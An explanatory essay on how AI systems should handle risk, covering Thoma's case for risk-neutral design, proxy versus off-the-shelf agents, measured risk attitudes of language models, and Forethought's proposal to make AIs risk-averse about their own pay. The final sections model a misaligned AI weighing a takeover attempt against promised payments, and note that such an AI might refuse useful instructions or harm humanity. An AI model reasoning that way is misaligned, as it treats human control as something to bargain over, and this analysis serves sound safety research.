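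The argument starts from standard design practice, in which designers write an objective function that scores how well an outcome meets the machine's goals, then program or train the machine to maximise the expected score. Thoma cites Russell and Norvig's textbook on AI, where a rational agent selects "an action that is expected to maximize its performance measure". Thoma takes this to mean the action with the highest expected score, though read literally it could also mean the action most likely to turn out best, which is the rule that gave the wrong answer for the ten miners. If every life adds the same amount to the score, the machine is *risk-neutral* about lives, meaning it treats a gamble as exactly as good as a sure amount equal to the gamble's expectation.

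Thoma argues that a person facing a single choice may reasonably be more cautious than risk neutrality requires. Suppose a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral centre chooses the second because the expected number saved is 1.5, and it would still do so if the chance were only 34%. Many people would save the one, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that.

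In another case, a self-driving car approaches a stumbling pedestrian. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 against 0.003, but Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

Justifying the cautious choice takes far more risk aversion in the second case than in the first. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² would save the one person for certain in the first case, but would still change lanes in the second. An expected-utility maximiser would stay in lane only if the second death counted for more than twice as much as the first. People who want the car to stay may therefore be responding to something other than risk, such as a reluctance to steer into danger, although Thoma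 asks us to assume that everything else is equal.

Suppose a designer settles 100 of these rescues at once, each independent of the others. Always choosing the sure option saves 100 people. Always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average, with only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. Over 100,000 lane decisions, always staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while always changing lanes kills 200 on average and has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. Thoma concludes that a designer should make the machines risk-neutral, because the total will almost certainly be better.

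So a cautious user and a neutral designer can both be reasonable, because they face different choices, but the machine can have only one setting. Thoma argues that we can't avoid the problem by saying that users and designers share responsibility, since each could fairly object to answering for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position.

Machines that follow their users' caution will almost certainly save fewer people overall, and their designers will know it. But neutral machines will sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain, a result their owners would not have chosen and may have to witness. Neutral machines also give companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. Thoma sees respect for reasonable disagreement as a good argument for letting users choose the setting. However, if two people use identical cars in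 the same way and only one happens to meet a stumbling pedestrian, it seems unfair to blame that person alone. This favours holding designers or companies responsible, and so letting them choose.

### Correlated outcomes and unequal burdens

Thoma's argument for neutrality assumes that the outcomes are independent, but copies of one program tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared fault makes every gamble in the rescue example fail, and that otherwise each gamble succeeds with probability 5/9. Each gamble still has a 50% chance of success overall, and 100 of them still save 150 people on average. But there is now a 10% chance of saving nobody, and more rescues will not reduce it. The designer can still prefer the gamble for its higher expectation, but can no longer say that it will almost certainly do better.

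An error in the probabilities has a similar effect. If the real chance of a crash when changing lanes is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the neutral policy leads to 400 deaths on average instead of 200, compared with 300 for staying in the lane. Luck averages out when the choice is repeated many times, but the extra deaths from a mistaken estimate add up.

Even with independent outcomes and correct probabilities, the designer may need a very large number of choices before the gamble with the higher expectation reliably saves more people than the sure option. If each gamble has a 34% chance of saving three people and the sure option saves one, 100 gambles have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than 100 sure options. It takes more than 30,000 gambles to bring that chance below 0.5%.

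Totals also don't show who bears the risk. Suppose each pair of accidents endangers four people, one at the first and three at the second. Someone equally likely to be any of the four has a 25% chance of survival if the team always goes to the first accident and a 37.5% chance if it always goes to the second, and so has good reason to want neutral machines. But if the first accident always involves fishing crews and the second always involves ferry passengers, the neutral policy cuts the crews' chance from 100% to 0 to give the passengers a 50% chance. Thoma sets this kind of unfairness aside, noting that expected utility theory can't distinguish harming a particular person for certain from tossing a coin to decide which of two people to harm. Thoma's argument is therefore strongest when the same people share the risks and benefits of many independent choices.

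### Proxies and off-the-shelf tools

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) apply the question to AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Their three reports compare two models of how such an agent relates to its user.

As a *proxy*, the agent represents the user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. This suits an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in the user's name. As an *off-the-shelf tool*, the agent is a means to good results, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or limits the range. This is comparable to retirement funds, where savers choose from a short menu with known track records and no option is all shares or all bonds. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab in which 10,000 dollars invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to about 390,000 dollars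 in a conservative portfolio, with a largest loss of 14% along the way, and to 892,000 in an aggressive one, with a largest loss of 44%.

The choice between the models depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious client learns that an adviser staked the client's savings on a wild bet that paid off. If caution is only a strategy for getting money, the client has lost nothing, and this view leaves room for a tool that follows a better strategy than the user's own. If the client also minds having risks taken on their behalf, the adviser has wronged them even though the bet paid off, and this view favours the proxy model.

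A proxy also needs good information about its user, which is hard to get. Clatterbuck and colleagues find that choices between hypothetical lotteries are a poor guide to what people do, and that different methods give inconsistent results. People's actual behaviour and general self-descriptions are better evidence, but too coarse for fine adjustment. They therefore suggest that sorting users into a few ready-made risk classes may work better than training an agent to match each person.

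Developers can also combine these approaches, for example by copying the user's attitude within limits or starting from a default that the user can partly adjust. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single language model that takes a target level of risk as an input, and compares it with models each trained for one fixed level, measured by expected shortfall. With such an input, users could choose α without the developer training a new model for each of them.

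A developer that doesn't know the user's attitude to risk still has to pick a default. Buchak argues for assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude. For example, a driver who finds that the rear seat belts are broken may make the passengers wait while he fixes them, without asking, but may not drive them unbelted without asking. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this treats exposure to loss as worse than being denied a chance of gain, which already presupposes a cautious attitude. Choosing a default is itself a decision under uncertainty, so the developer needs its own reading of "maximise" to make it.

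A model may also have an attitude to risk that nobody chose. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, five of the six models ranked in almost the same order, from boldest to most cautious, across three tasks. A model's past choices may still be a poor guide to its future ones, because its attitude can change with the stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk when that value was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. A risk-neutral fund manager who tested such a model with a small sum would find it more cautious with the whole fund.

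### Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs

So far the question has been how an AI should handle risks to other people. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published in June by a research organisation, concerns the AI's attitude to its *own* resources, such as money and computing power. The proposal is to train AIs to be cautious about these, as a safeguard in case they turn out *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The utility function that Forethought recommends is

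u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α sets how cautious it is. In the main example α is 0.01. This AI would take 40 dollars for sure over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, because the sure sum has a utility of 0.330 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.316. It finds the gamble as good as 38 dollars.

The aim is to make cooperation cheap to buy. Imagine a misaligned AI that wants paperclips and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it maximises expected resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. With the function above, no prize has a utility greater than 1, so the attempt is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay x dollars, the promise is worth

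0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about 394. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day. A median maximiser would not be as safe. It would rebel as soon as its chance of success rose above one half, however reliable the payment.

Many values of α would work. With α = 0.000001, the necessary payment is about 3.94 million dollars, which Forethought thinks might still be worth paying for very capable work. However, an AI with this α would prefer the gamble in the 40-dollar example. If α is too high, the AI prefers petty theft. For example, it would choose a 99% chance of stealing 10 dollars over a 51% chance of earning 394 dollars if α is above about 0.07.

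### Why a curved utility and not a risk function

Forethought prefers this exponential utility function to a rank-dependent rule such as Buchak's, partly because its utility has an upper limit, though a rank-dependent rule could use the same bounded utility. Another reason is that the AI's other risks don't affect its choices. The function ranks options by a generalized mean, and the generalized means of independent gambles add up. An independent risk that the AI faces whatever it does therefore adds the same amount to every option and, if that amount is finite, doesn't change their order. Trainers can then tell which choice to reward without knowing how rich the AI thinks it is or whether it counts payments to its copies as its own. They would need to know this under a rank-dependent rule, because background uncertainty can change the ranking.

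Forethought also wants a kind of caution that an AI won't reason its way out of. An AI that maximises this utility satisfies the independence axiom, so traders can't exploit it the way they can exploit a median maximiser. By Samuelson's theorem, if it refuses one gamble, it will also refuse any number of independent copies of it.

Thoma would count this last property against the function if the quantity were lives. A rescue centre with an exponential utility cautious enough to save one person for certain would also save 100 for certain, and give up a gamble that is over 99.9% likely to do at least as well. Forethought can accept this because the AI's caution applies to its own pay. For other people's money or lives, the developer can design the payments to make the AI neutral. For a result R, it could pay

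x = −(1/α) ln(1 − kR)

where k is small enough to keep kR below 1. The payment then has utility kR, so the AI maximises the expectation of R. If α is 0.01 and the best result has kR = 0.9, the AI earns 230 dollars for the best result and 60 for one half as good. It is then indifferent between the half-as-good result for certain and an even chance of the best or nothing.

### Objections and replies

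The scheme fails if the AI is more confident of taking over than of being paid, because no payment can then make up the difference. Forethought accepts this, and hopes that earlier, weaker AIs would reveal their misalignment for a fee and help align later ones. If they didn't, caution might only delay a rebellion until it was likely to succeed. Paying for that help is also difficult when nobody can yet judge the work. Forethought suggests audits, and bonuses paid once people can tell whether the work was good.

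Another problem is that the function has an upper limit but no lower one. Forethought describes an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, with the same utility function applied to the number of blue clips minus the number of red. It would rather have no paperclips than take a gamble with a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones and otherwise an unlimited supply of blue. An AI that felt this way about human welfare might refuse useful instructions because of remote dangers, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Forethought recommends that developers avoid combining this kind of caution with the goal of maximising welfare, and instead aim for AIs that follow instructions within set limits. This narrows the proposal considerably, since its safety then depends on what else the AI wants.

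It is also uncertain whether training with small sums would affect an AI's behaviour when the prize is the world. Forethought suggests training on prizes below 1,000 dollars and testing on prizes up to 100,000, and reports early experiments in which caution carried over to enormous stakes substantially but imperfectly. The benchmark results suggest how large a change training would have to produce. Giving up 5% of the value of an even chance of 20 dollars or nothing implies an α of about 0.01, as in Forethought's example, but giving up 15% of the value of an even chance of 20 million dollars or nothing implies an α of about 0.00000003. An AI with a constant α of 0.01 would swap the second gamble for 70 dollars.
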